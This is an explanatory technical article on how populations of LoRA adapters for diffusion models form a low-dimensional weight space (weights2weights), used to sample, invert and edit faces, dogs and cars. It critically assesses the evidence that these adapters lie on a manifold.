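# Low-dimensional structure in diffusion-model weights, and steering concepts by editing the weights

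## What is meant by a concept in the weights, and by editing it?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by removing noise in many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. What it draws depends on its weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers adjusted during training. People often train a model a little further to draw something new, such as a particular face or dog. This extra training, called fine-tuning, makes a small change to the weights. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of these changes and found that they vary in an orderly way. Moving the weights in certain directions can give the person in the image a beard or turn them into somebody else. Other researchers look for concepts in the weights of a single model, or in the signals that pass through a model while it runs. All of these researchers use the words "concept" and "direction", but for different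 objects, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one object for evidence about another.

### From a prompt to a picture

Training uses captioned images. The training program adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image, the caption and the noise level. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time.

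*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) gives 25 to 1,000 such steps as examples. Its method needs much less computation because the diffusion model works on a small array instead of on pixels. One network compresses the image into this array, and another turns the finished array back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the openly released family of models behind most of the work on weight editing, has this design. In its first version, the array has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

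The part that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the array through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. The prompt comes in along the way, through layers of a type known as cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Each cross-attention layer then computes

Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (prompt vectors), V = W_V · (prompt vectors)

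and outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where d is the length of the vectors that the layer compares. Every position in the image has a query, a row of Q. The better that query matches a word's key in K, the more of that word's value in V flows into that position. With the prompt "a dog in a red hat", the positions where the hat is forming can draw heavily on "red". A change to W_Q thus alters which words a position draws on, while a change to W_V alters what each word contributes. The U-Net also contains self-attention layers, where the image features supply the queries, keys and values alike.

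These formulas also show how weights differ from activations. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are weights, which stay the same for every prompt and every step. Q, K and V are activations, which the network computes anew in each run, and Q also changes between denoising steps as the image takes shape. A weight edit changes the matrices themselves, so it applies to every later run. Activation steering changes activations during a run and leaves the weights as they are.

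### Teaching the model one subject

A text prompt cannot describe one particular dog well enough for a model to draw that dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solves this by fine-tuning the model on three to five photographs of the subject, each captioned "a [V] dog". The placeholder [V] is a rare piece of text with almost no meaning for the model. Ordinary words such as "special" work badly because the model must first unlearn their meaning, and the tokenizer may split a random string into single letters that have their own associations. The caption includes the word "dog" so that the model can use what it has already learned about how dogs stand, move and look from behind.

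This has a price. As training goes on, the model slowly loses the ability to draw other dogs, and the subject tends to appear only in the poses of the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues therefore have the original model draw about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog" and add a term to the training error:

error on the photographs with "a [V] dog" + λ × error on the model's own pictures with "a dog"

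The added term preserves the wider class, and λ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how much that term counts. The procedure takes about 1,000 training steps and five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

Ruiz and colleagues got their best likenesses by fine-tuning every layer, which means a complete new set of weights for each subject. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs far less. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

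W + αBA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and α sets the adapter's strength, so setting α to 0 restores the original model. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. After training, one can permanently add the scaled product BA to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

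In the widest part of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 U-Net, the value matrix W_V of a cross-attention layer turns prompt vectors of 768 numbers into vectors of 1,280, so it has 768 × 1,280 = 983,040 entries. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 768 + 1,280 = 2,048. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate that a whole face adapter, which changes the query and value matrices in 16 attention blocks, has 99,648 numbers. The full U-Net has 859,520,964, according to Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet* page, or about 8,600 times as many.

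*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024) says that its face adapters modify only the cross-attention layers, but it also reports 99,648 parameters per adapter, and cross-attention alone would give 49,728. The total fits only if the adapters also modify the self-attention layers, as they do in the breakdown by Grävinghoff and colleagues. So editing the weights of these adapters affects how parts of the image relate to one another, as well as how the prompt influences the image.

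### An adapter as a point

An adapter's A and B matrices contain 99,648 numbers in total. Listed one after another, these numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 99,648 dimensions, called the adapter's weight space. Each point in this space is one complete setting of the adapter. An adapter for another person is another point, and a collection of adapters is a cloud of points.

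Suppose an adapter had just three numbers, and four people's adapters sat at (−2, −2, 0.1), (−1, −1, −0.1), (1, 1, −0.1) and (2, 2, 0.1). These points lie close to one straight line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such lines. It subtracts the average point, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Here the leading direction is (1, 1, 0), and it accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation, so a single number, the adapter's position along the line, describes each adapter almost as well as all three.

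That line is a linear subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few fixed directions. (Strictly, if PCA has subtracted a nonzero average, the subspace is shifted away from the origin.) A plane is a two-dimensional linear subspace. A manifold is a more general shape, a smooth surface of few dimensions that may bend. The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) lie on a circle, which is a one-dimensional manifold because one angle fixes the position. PCA can only fit flat shapes, so it needs two directions to cover these points, and the two account for equal shares of the variance.

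Curvature affects whether adapters can be mixed. The average of two points on a line or plane is also on it, but the average of two opposite points on a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle. Similarly, mixing two good adapters could produce a broken one if working adapters lay on a strongly curved surface, whereas one could mix and extend them freely if they filled a flat region. Dravid and colleagues hypothesize that identity adapters lie on a manifold, and then model it as a linear subspace, which they call weights2weights.

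Low rank is different from low dimension. The rank of each update is set to 1 before training, which still leaves almost all of the 99,648 numbers free to vary from one adapter to the next. The adapters of many people might also lie close to a space of far fewer dimensions, but this can only be established by examining a collection of adapters.

Different coordinates can also describe the same update. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A moves the point but leaves the product BA, and therefore every picture, unchanged. Reversing the signs of both matrices moves the point to the opposite side of the origin, and the model still draws the same face. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes many such symmetries in neural networks. Because of them, the distance between two lists of weights can be a poor guide to how differently two models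 behave. All the adapters in a collection modify the same base model, which helps, and Grävinghoff and colleagues regard this as the condition that makes comparing them meaningful at all. But the ambiguity between A and B remains, and a straight line through these coordinates is generally a curve in the space of actual updates BA.

When adapters are points in a space, a concept in the weights can be defined exactly as a direction in that space. The concept *beard*, for example, is a direction n, a list of 99,648 numbers, such that the adapter θ + γn generates the same person with more of a beard as γ grows. Editing the concept means adding γn to θ. PCA finds the directions along which adapters vary, but not what the variation means. To find the beard direction, someone has to label each adapter by whether its person has a beard, then fit a direction that separates the two groups.

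The idea comes from an earlier type of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture in a single pass. Around 2020, several groups found that moving a latent vector along fixed directions changed a face's age or gender. InterFaceGAN found its directions by fitting a linear classifier to labelled examples, and GANSpace found them with PCA, without labels. In their conference slides, Dravid and colleagues trace the idea further back, to linear models of face images from the late 1990s. A latent vector in a GAN gives one picture, whereas a point in weight space is a whole model, which can generate the edited person in many scenes.

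### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The best-supported claim is that many fine-tuned updates to one base model, each for a different member of the same family of things, fill a small and orderly part of weight space. The evidence comes from analyzing clouds of adapters without using the base weights W. Every adapter adds its update to the same W, so including W would shift every point equally and leave the cloud's shape unchanged. Findings about the cloud are therefore about differences between fine-tuned models, although the cloud may carry indirect traces of the base model, which influences the updates that training arrives at.

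A separate claim is that a single pretrained model's own matrices contain concept directions that a person can find and read. Testing this requires decomposing W itself, but doesn't require a population of fine-tuned models. Either claim could be true without the other. Adapters might share directions even if nobody can interpret the base matrix they were trained on, or the base matrix might have interpretable directions even if its adapters have none in common.

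Finding flat structure in the weights is compatible with the claim that activations lie on curved surfaces. A point in activation space describes a single run, for one prompt, one sample of starting noise and one step. Activations depend on the weights through nonlinear operations such as the softmax, so a straight path in weight space can trace a curve in activation space. The search for structure in a diffusion model's signals predates the work on populations of adapters. Dravid and colleagues point to earlier attempts in the innermost layer of the U-Net, in the starting noise and in the encoded text.

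### Scoring an edit

An edit meant to add a beard should do so while keeping the person recognisable and the rest of the picture unchanged. When the rest of the picture does change, the cause is often entanglement, the tendency of an edit aimed at one attribute to change others too. To test an edit, researchers usually generate pictures before and after it from the same prompts and starting noise, and compare them with automatic scores.

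To score identity, Dravid and colleagues find the person's face in both pictures, turn each face into a vector with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and measure how similar the vectors are. A higher score is better. The score leaves out the background, the clothes and anyone else in the scene. Some successful edits also lower the score, since a change of apparent gender ought to alter the face somewhat. A score well below 1 need not mean failure, since Ruiz and colleagues report 0.774 for real photographs of the subjects on a comparable measure of likeness for pets and objects.

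LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and a lower score means that less has changed. It gives one score for the whole image, so it counts a beard that the edit was meant to add in the same way as a wall that changed colour by accident. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Grävinghoff and colleagues warn that LPIPS is not a reliable proxy for identity, because an average can hide whether damaged adapters produced meaningless texture or a well-formed face of someone else.

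Neither the identity score nor LPIPS measures whether the edit worked. If the edit didn't change the image at all, the identity score would be perfect and LPIPS would be zero. Dravid and colleagues therefore add the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text description, here a caption naming the desired attribute. They admit that it is noisy for faces, because captions are too coarse for details such as the narrowness of someone's eyes. A caricature can also score highly, since an exaggerated feature may fit its caption very well. To back up the scores, they asked 25 people to choose between edited images. Grävinghoff and colleagues treat the images themselves as their main evidence.

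## How is a space of weights built for one family of things, such as faces, dogs or cars?

Finding a direction such as *beard* requires a large collection of labelled adapters, so Dravid and colleagues first made one. They fine-tuned the same base model about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of a different synthetic person, then used PCA to fit a linear subspace to the resulting weights. They can use this subspace, called weights2weights (w2w), to sample weights for a person who doesn't exist, find weights for a person in a photograph, and change one attribute of a person the weights already encode.

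Training the adapters takes most of the computing time. Training one on several pictures takes about 220 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a single A100 would need roughly 165 days to train the whole collection.

### One photograph, ten pictures, one adapter

The people come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald". Dravid and colleagues wanted each adapter to learn one consistent appearance, but two photographs of the same celebrity can look like different people. They therefore used a separate image generator to make ten pictures of the person in each photograph. They trained one adapter on those ten pictures and gave it the original photograph's labels.

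An "identity" in this work is a person as they look in one photograph, so one person can have several adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues, who reused the released collection, count 64,974 adapters but only 9,256 distinct people, with a median of six adapters each. Dravid and colleagues had to remove about 1,000 adapters from the training data to hold out 100 people for testing, since otherwise it would have contained near-duplicates of the test cases. Grävinghoff and colleagues split the collection by adapter instead, and they warn that this makes their own held-out scores optimistic.

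The labels are also unevenly distributed. Of the adapters, 48.3 per cent are labelled as male and 2.5 per cent as bald, and none are labelled as wearing a hat.

The fine-tuning follows the DreamBooth recipe, with the prompt "[v] person" and a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The base model is Realistic Vision v5.1, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training for photorealistic portraits. Grävinghoff and colleagues show where the 99,648 numbers of each adapter come from. Take an attention block in which the image features have C numbers. Three of its four adapted matrices have C rows and C columns, so a rank-1 update to each needs 2C numbers. The fourth, the value matrix of cross-attention, receives prompt vectors of 768 numbers and needs C + 768. That makes 7C + 768 per block, and the U-Net has five blocks with C = 320, five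 with C = 640 and six with C = 1,280:

5 × 3,008 + 5 × 5,248 + 6 × 9,728 = 99,648

The numbers always go into the list in the same order, so a given coordinate refers to the same entry of the same matrix in every adapter.

### From 65,000 adapters to a basis

Dravid and colleagues look for a smaller, flat space within the full space of 99,648 dimensions. They point out that one could tune the weights for any purpose, so there is no reason to expect a random setting to produce a person.

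The input to PCA is a table with 64,974 rows, one per adapter, and 99,648 columns. The files that Dravid and colleagues released include the mean and standard deviation of each column, for use in converting between an adapter's weights and its coordinates in w2w. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every weight an equal chance to influence the result. Without this step, the leading components would mostly follow whichever matrices happen to have the largest entries. A model in w2w space then has the form

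θ = μ + s ⊙ (β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β_m w_m)

Here μ is the average adapter, s is the list of standard deviations, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions PCA found, in order of how much the adapters vary along them. Only the coefficients β differ from person to person. The released basis has 10,000 directions, so 10,000 coefficients replace 99,648 weights. Dravid and colleagues' published code can save a model either as coefficients or as an ordinary LoRA adapter.

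The saving applies only per person, because the basis itself has 99,648 × 10,000 entries, or about 996 million, which is more than the U-Net it modifies. The basis also has more directions than there are distinct people in the collection, so some directions must reflect differences between adapters of the same person, such as a change of hairstyle between two photographs or chance differences between training runs.

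Moving along a single component changes several attributes of a face at once. The first component appears to change age, hair colour and hairstyle, the second gender and skin complexion, and the third age, complexion and facial hair. Editing just one attribute therefore also requires labels and a classifier.

Adding the adapters of two people from w2w gives a blend of the two rather than a model that can draw both, because both adapters use the same directions. An adapter for something else can lie almost at right angles to the space, and then addition works. Dravid and colleagues add a separately trained "Pixar" style adapter to a person's adapter, and the combined model draws that person in that style.

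### Drawing a new person

To sample a new model, Dravid and colleagues draw each coefficient from its own normal distribution:

β_k ~ N(μ_k, σ_k²)

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the k-th coefficient across the training adapters. Putting the drawn coefficients into the formula for θ gives weights that can be loaded into the base model, which can then be prompted like any personalised model. The new person keeps the same face in different scenes.

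Drawing the coefficients separately is safe only if they are close to independent. PCA guarantees only that they are uncorrelated across the training set, which is a weaker condition. For example, the two coordinates of points spread evenly around a circle are uncorrelated, but drawing them separately usually gives a point off the circle. Dravid and colleagues checked for dependence by plotting the first three coefficients. Each has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and each pair forms a round cloud, as independent normal variables would. They acknowledge that other combinations of components may behave differently.

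The choice of coordinates strongly affects how varied the sampled faces are, as a later experiment by Grävinghoff and colleagues shows. They trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes each adapter as a list of 79,872 numbers and then rebuilds the adapter from it. When they sampled each number independently, the rebuilt adapters produced well-formed faces, but nearly the same face every time. When they instead ran PCA on the encoded adapters and sampled coefficients for 256 principal components, the faces differed clearly in gender, age, hairstyle and colouring. A visible trait such as long hair depends on many coordinates changing together, and independent samples along the original coordinates mostly cancel one another out. The experiment used the autoencoder's space rather than the raw weights, but the same reasoning applies to both.

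A sampling method could also produce realistic faces by copying its training data. Dravid and colleagues checked for this by finding, for each sampled model, the training model whose coefficients point in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity. The pictures show that each sampled model and its nearest neighbour depict different people who share some features. One sampled person has the neighbour's jawline and eye shape, another has the facial hair, and another has the nose and eyes.

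This comparison is decent evidence against copying, but it has two weaknesses. It uses only a few pictures, with no identity score between sample and neighbour. The nearest adapter in weight space also may not have the most similar face, so the collection could contain a closer match. An exact copy was never very likely, though, because so many coefficients would have to match by chance. The more informative result is that independent draws produce realistic and consistent people at all.

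### Fitting the space to one photograph

Inversion starts from a photograph and looks for the point in w2w space whose model draws the person in it. The procedure resembles DreamBooth training with the prompt "[v] person", but the program can only adjust the 10,000 coefficients, while the basis stays fixed:

minimise over β: E[ w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(β)(x_t, c, t)‖² ]

Here ε is the true noise, x_t is the compressed photograph with the noise of step t added, c is the prompt, w_t is a weight that depends on the step, and θ(β) is the adapter with coefficients β. Equation 3 of the paper has "max" where the expression above has "minimise". This must be a misprint, because maximising the error would train the network to predict the noise as badly as possible, and the conference slides describe the method as the standard denoising objective with a subspace constraint.

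The program makes 400 passes over the single photograph. It leaves out DreamBooth's additional loss term, which also trains the model on pictures of other people. Dravid and colleagues argue that the subspace makes this term unnecessary, because every point in the subspace has what the training adapters have in common.

The researchers tested inversion on 100 photographs from FFHQ, a set of face images separate from CelebA, and compared it with two ways of training a rank-1 DreamBooth adapter with all its weights free to change. The first used only the photograph, and the second used several pictures of the person, which they generated from that photograph in the same way as for the original collection.

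| Method | Training images | Numbers adjusted | Time on one A100 | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth with LoRA | several | 99,648 | 220 s | 0.69 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | one | 99,648 | 200 s | 0.43 |
| w2w inversion | one | 10,000 | 55 s | 0.64 |

With one image, the constraint thus recovers about four fifths of the difference between the two DreamBooth results. It helps by reducing overfitting. An adapter with 99,648 free parameters can reproduce a single photograph without learning what the person looks like otherwise, and it then generates either a damaged version of that photograph or a random stranger. This is harder in w2w space, where the weights can change only along directions in which people differ. Dravid and colleagues also find the pictures from multi-image DreamBooth less realistic than their own, despite its higher score, and suspect that the generated training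 images are the cause.

The 55 seconds per inversion don't include the time needed to build the space. Each inversion is 165 seconds faster than multi-image DreamBooth, so if each training adapter takes 220 seconds, it would take about 87,000 photographs to make up the time spent training them. Anyone who downloads the released basis can skip that training.

Two established methods for personalising a model from a single image scored close to w2w on the same identity test. Celeb-Basis, which looks for the person among the vectors that represent the prompt, scored 0.60, and IP-Adapter FaceID, which feeds a face image to the model through additional layers, scored 0.62. In a user study, twenty people judged ten sets of images on likeness, match to the prompt and variety. They preferred w2w to Celeb-Basis in 86.6 per cent of comparisons and to IP-Adapter FaceID in 77.2 per cent. Since the identity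 scores were so close, part of that preference probably comes from w2w's better variety and fit to the prompt.

The number of coefficients was chosen by eye. With the first 1,000 components, the model did not draw a consistent person. With 20,000, it overfitted to the source photograph and produced faces with visible defects whatever the starting noise. The best balance was 10,000, still a tenth of the adapter's original dimensions.

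### What happens to paintings and cartoons?

The adapters in the collection all encode photorealistic people, but Dravid and colleagues used the same procedure to invert paintings, cartoons, sketches and even non-human figures. The resulting models drop the style of the source image and draw realistic people who share prominent features with the originals, such as the blonde hairstyle and nose of one, the defined jawline and lips of another, and the head shape and big nose of a third. A prompt can put the person on a tennis court or turn them back into a painting.

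This is expected of a projection, because the program looks for the closest match in a space of realistic people and so has to express a cartoon's big nose as a human one. Some of the realism may instead come from the base model, Realistic Vision, which was already trained on photographic portraits. The pictures do not show how much each contributes.

How well the method works on a given face depends on what the collection contains, but not in a simple way. Inversion captured a child's main features even though CelebA has almost no babies, while faces with other rare attributes came out wrong.

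### Does a larger collection help?

Dravid and colleagues rebuilt the space from smaller collections of adapters, refitting PCA each time and inverting the same 100 photographs. The average identity score rises with the number of adapters and approaches the 0.69 of multi-image DreamBooth. They attribute the increase to the fact that each added adapter can extend the space towards faces it could not represent before.

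Smaller collections may do worse because they contain fewer kinds of face, or because they give the program fewer coefficients to adjust. After PCA subtracts the average, N adapters span at most N − 1 dimensions, so a collection of 5,000 supplies at most 4,999 coefficients. Using the same number of coefficients for every collection would separate these explanations.

A larger collection also makes the attribute directions less alike. For each pair of CelebA attributes, Dravid and colleagues measured the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel. The average falls as the collection grows, as does the similarity for pairs one would expect to be correlated, such as "male" and "beard", "young" and "bald", or "black hair" and "pale skin".

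More adapters from the same source don't change how often beards and maleness occur together in CelebA, but they do include more men without beards, which helps a classifier tell the two apart. Part of the fall may also be due to geometry. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.025 in 1,000, so directions tend to look more separate as the number of dimensions grows.

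### Dogs and cars

To find out whether faces are special, Dravid and colleagues built two more spaces, one for dogs and one for cars. For the dog space, they used Stable Diffusion to generate images of the 120 breeds in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. They trained one adapter per breed and applied PCA to the adapters. No ready-made attribute labels existed, so they had GPT-4, a language model, label each breed, for instance as having wavy hair or not. They then fitted linear classifiers to the PCA coefficients, as they had for faces. They built the car space the same way, with one adapter for each of 197 types of car, but took the training images from an existing dataset.

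The dog and car edits work in the examples shown. A small golden retriever becomes bigger, and a red van turns into a sports car. The pictures in each row start from the same noise, so a reader can see what else has changed. But these pictures are the only evidence, because the paper gives no identity, LPIPS or CLIP scores for dogs or cars, and its user studies cover only faces.

For the small collections, the evidence comes almost entirely from the pictures. Any 120 points lie in a flat space of at most 119 dimensions, whatever they represent, so the existence of a dog subspace is not a discovery in itself. Unless the points happen to fit in fewer dimensions, a linear classifier using all 119 can also separate them perfectly under any labels, including random ones, so a good fit to GPT-4's labels would prove little. The pictures are evidence because they show that moving along the fitted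 direction changes the dog in the intended way and still leaves a dog. A score for this on breeds outside the training set would make the case much stronger.

The dog experiment is also easier than the face experiment because its training pictures came from Stable Diffusion, which could evidently draw these breeds already. Each dog adapter therefore encodes something close to what such a model can already generate, whereas a face adapter has to add a particular person's appearance.

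Snap Research, where part of the work took place, uses its project page to encourage others to test how general the method is. The public release contains the 120 dog adapters but lists none for cars, so outsiders can re-examine the dog adapters immediately but would have to rebuild the car adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues worked only with faces and leave the dog adapters for future research.

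### One base model, and the newer ones

All the face results use Realistic Vision v5.1, which shares the design of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The dog adapters have 99,648 coordinates, as the face adapters do, which is consistent with the same design. Newer generators have weight matrices that differ in number and shape, so they can't use this basis, and a new base model needs a new collection of adapters.

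No one appears to have published such a replication for faces, dogs or cars. Grävinghoff and colleagues independently re-analyzed the original adapters and confirmed that one can blend two people or edit an attribute directly in the raw weights. They also trained new adapters, with rank 2 instead of rank 1, but used the same base model and training procedure.

The closest test on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, concerns artistic styles. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SDXL style adapters from a subspace of 16 components fitted to the other adapters. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) reports that 3,360 adapters for diffusion models form clusters in weight space that match 140 styles. Both results suggest that separately trained adapters are organised for other families of concepts too. Neither study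 draws new models from the space or fits one to a photograph.

*HyperLoRA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a linear space of adapters, but learns it without first building a collection of trained adapters. In its face space for SDXL, each adapter matrix is a weighted sum of 128 basis matrices, which reduces an adapter from 11.6 million numbers to 0.14 million. The method learns the basis directly from 4.4 million portraits, together with a network that predicts the coefficients from a photograph, so a new person requires no fitting. Training took about ten days on 16 A100s, or some 3,800 GPU-hours, close to the roughly 4,000 that the w2w collection would take at 220 seconds per adapter.

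HyperLoRA shows that a linear space with relatively few dimensions is large enough for recognisable faces on a newer generator. Its training forces the adapters into that space, so it doesn't show that they would fall into one without that constraint. The same limit applies to *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (Manor, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which cites w2w as its inspiration and trains a basis of 32 adapters for FLUX.1-Kontext, a recent image-editing model. Given a pair of images before and after a change, such as a man without and with a hat, a network mixes the 32 adapters into one that makes the same change to another picture. The basis is learned jointly because a direct copy of w2w would need a separately trained adapter for every kind of edit and a new fit for each task. The method also mixes the products BA, whereas w2w mixes the entries of A and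 B before multiplying them, which introduces cross-terms between one adapter's B and another's A.

Researchers still disagree about whether generated adapters can match those trained in the ordinary way. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of LoRA research, concludes that generated adapters usually do worse and adds that researchers have tested them mainly on personalisation. The w2w scores of 0.64 and 0.69 are consistent with that conclusion. But *DiffLoRA* (2024), which uses a diffusion model to generate adapter weights, reports that its adapters consistently beat those trained with DreamBooth.

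## Do these weights really lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

Dravid and colleagues used PCA to fit a flat space of 10,000 dimensions to their face adapters, then sampled new people from it. But PCA can fit a flat space to any cloud of points, including random noise. Showing that the adapters lie on a low-dimensional manifold requires tests that an unstructured cloud would fail.

### What would count as evidence?

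An obvious test is to measure how much of the variance the leading principal components hold. If ten components held 99 per cent, the adapters would lie close to a flat space of ten dimensions. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a curved surface of few dimensions can spread its variance widely. Take the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 128t, sin 128t)

A curve can have each of its points fixed by a single number, t, and still have its variance spread equally across 256 PCA directions. The number of PCA components needed is therefore only an upper limit on the dimension of a manifold.

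The fitted space should also be able to rebuild adapters that were left out of the fit. This is harder than rebuilding the training adapters, since any N adapters fit exactly into N − 1 dimensions. One also has to look at the pictures a rebuilt adapter produces, because PCA doesn't distinguish the weights that shape a face from those that hardly matter.

Moving an adapter's weights off the manifold should make the faces it generates worse. If it still generated good faces after a large random change in any direction, good adapters would fill the whole space instead of lying on a low-dimensional surface.

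All of these results should be compared with a null population. Shuffling each weight's values across the adapters, independently of the other weights, would preserve the spread of each weight but destroy the correlations between weights. A stricter comparison would use adapters trained from the same base model on unrelated subjects, to show whether the structure has anything to do with faces.

### How much variance do a few directions hold?

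Grävinghoff and colleagues ran PCA on about 5,734 of the w2w adapters, after their autoencoder encoded each one as 79,872 numbers. The last column below is a separate calculation, not from their paper, for the same number of random points scattered equally in all 79,872 directions.

| Leading components | Share of variance, encoded adapters | Share of variance, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | about 0.03% |
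| 10 | 11.9% | about 0.3% |
| 256 | 40.9% | about 7% |

The encoded adapters are clearly more organised than noise, but 59 per cent of their variance lies outside the first 256 directions. That figure describes the autoencoder's latent space, and the figure for the raw weights could differ. Still, Dravid and colleagues found something similar in the raw weights, where 1,000 components were too few to generate a consistent person and 10,000 worked best.

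The 10,000 dimensions outnumber the 9,256 people in the collection. A flat space of 9,255 dimensions can always hold one average adapter per person exactly, so a 10,000-dimensional fit to this collection is no evidence that faces in general need so few dimensions. Better evidence comes from w2w's success in the inversion test, which used photographs from outside the collection. Fitting the same photographs in a random flat space of 10,000 dimensions would show how much of that success is due to the directions PCA found and how much to having fewer numbers to adjust.

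The share of variance captured is also only a rough guide to what a model draws. Grävinghoff and colleagues could sample realistic and clearly different people using the 256 components with 40.9 per cent of the variance. Yet when the autoencoder rebuilds an existing adapter, it loses less than one per cent of the variation in the weights, and the picture still changes visibly, with an average LPIPS of about 0.22. A sampled adapter only has to draw some plausible person, whereas a rebuilt adapter has to draw one particular person, so a space large enough for sampling can be much too small for rebuilding.

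### Does a nonlinear model find a smaller space?

If the adapters lay on a strongly curved surface, a nonlinear model should be able to describe them with far fewer numbers than PCA. Grävinghoff and colleagues use a nonlinear autoencoder that cuts an adapter's 99,648 weights into 312 pieces of 320 numbers, padding the last one. An eight-layer transformer turns each piece into 256 numbers, taking the other pieces into account, and a matching decoder turns these numbers back into weights. They train it without labels to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt weights.

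The encoded adapter has 80 per cent as many numbers as the original, which is too little compression to show that a smaller curved space exists. A direct test would shrink the code to a few hundred numbers and compare the rebuilt faces with those PCA produces from the same number of components.

Another hint comes from repeated encoding. Projecting a point onto a surface a second time does nothing, because the point is already there. Grävinghoff and colleagues passed adapters through the autoencoder ten times. The pictures behaved almost as they would under a projection, with an LPIPS of 0.23 after one pass and only 0.36 after ten. But the weights kept drifting from the originals. Their R² (1 is a perfect match) fell by 0.004 per pass over the first five passes and by 0.007 per pass over the next five, to about 0.945. The autoencoder therefore keeps moving the weights in ways that have little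 effect on the face, and its output doesn't define a fixed surface.

An autoencoder can handle adapters of different ranks together, which PCA on raw weights cannot. A rank-1 adapter has 99,648 numbers and a rank-2 adapter has 199,296, so they aren't points in the same weight space. But a rank-1 update is also a rank-2 update whose second part is zero, so Grävinghoff and colleagues could train a single autoencoder on both kinds by reserving enough room for rank 2 and leaving half of it empty for rank 1. It rebuilt recognisable people at either rank, with an LPIPS of 0.29 for rank 1 and 0.35 for rank 2. The 99,648 dimensions of the face adapters partly reflect a choice of file format, and "a tenth of the dimensions" depends on that choice too.

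### What happens away from the trained adapters?

To see how faces break down, Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the weights:

θ′ = θ + ασε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights across the population, ε is a list of independent random numbers, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5 the people were still broadly recognisable. At 0.75 most of the pictures showed only texture, with no face, and at 1.0 all of them were noise.

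They conclude that valid adapters occupy only a narrow band around each trained one. That holds for random directions but not for all directions, as their own interpolation test shows. Moving in a straight line through the raw weights from one person's adapter to another's gives a valid face all the way. The distances in the two tests are comparable. Noise at α = 0.75 moves an adapter by roughly three quarters of the typical distance between an adapter and the average adapter. The midpoint between two unrelated adapters is about 0.71 of that distance from each, if the two lie roughly at right angles as seen from the average, as unrelated points in many dimensions usually do. Changes of about the same size can therefore destroy the face or leave it intact, depending on their direction.

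This is some of the best evidence that good adapters fill an organised region, although the comparison isn't quite fair. The midpoint is closer to the average adapter and the noisy adapter is further away, so part of the damage may come from the size of the weights. The noise also uses the same σ everywhere, which is too much for matrices with small entries. Scaling the noise to each weight's spread would fix that second problem.

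Noise in the autoencoder's latent space degraded the images less. At α = 0.75 the people were clearly recognisable, and at 1.0 the model tended to draw a distorted or different face instead of texture. The decoder has learned to produce weights that look like those of face adapters, so it may remove the parts of the noise that don't fit. The same relative amount of noise may also change the weights less when it is added in the latent space. Measuring how far the decoded weights moved would distinguish these explanations. In either case, the result shows that a network can learn what valid face adapters have in common, but it doesn't show how many dimensions they need.

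### Is the structure flat?

Linear interpolation works between the pairs of people shown, which suggests that the region is close to flat on that scale. Attribute edits also test flatness, because a direction fitted to the whole population should work from many starting points only if the attribute corresponds to roughly the same direction throughout the region.

Grävinghoff and colleagues found their directions by ridge regression, which looks for the list of coefficients v that minimises

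‖Zv − y‖² + λ‖v‖²

Z holds the encoded adapters, one per row, and y holds their labels, both with the average subtracted. The second term, with λ = 1, discourages large coefficients. Adding a multiple of v to an encoded adapter gives the edit. About 2.5 per cent of the collection is labelled "bald", which would be about 143 of the training adapters. In the "bald" edit, the hairline recedes smoothly until the head is bare, while the expression, skin tone and framing stay the same. The same regression on the raw weights gives much the same edit, so the nonlinear code isn't needed to make the edit a straight line.

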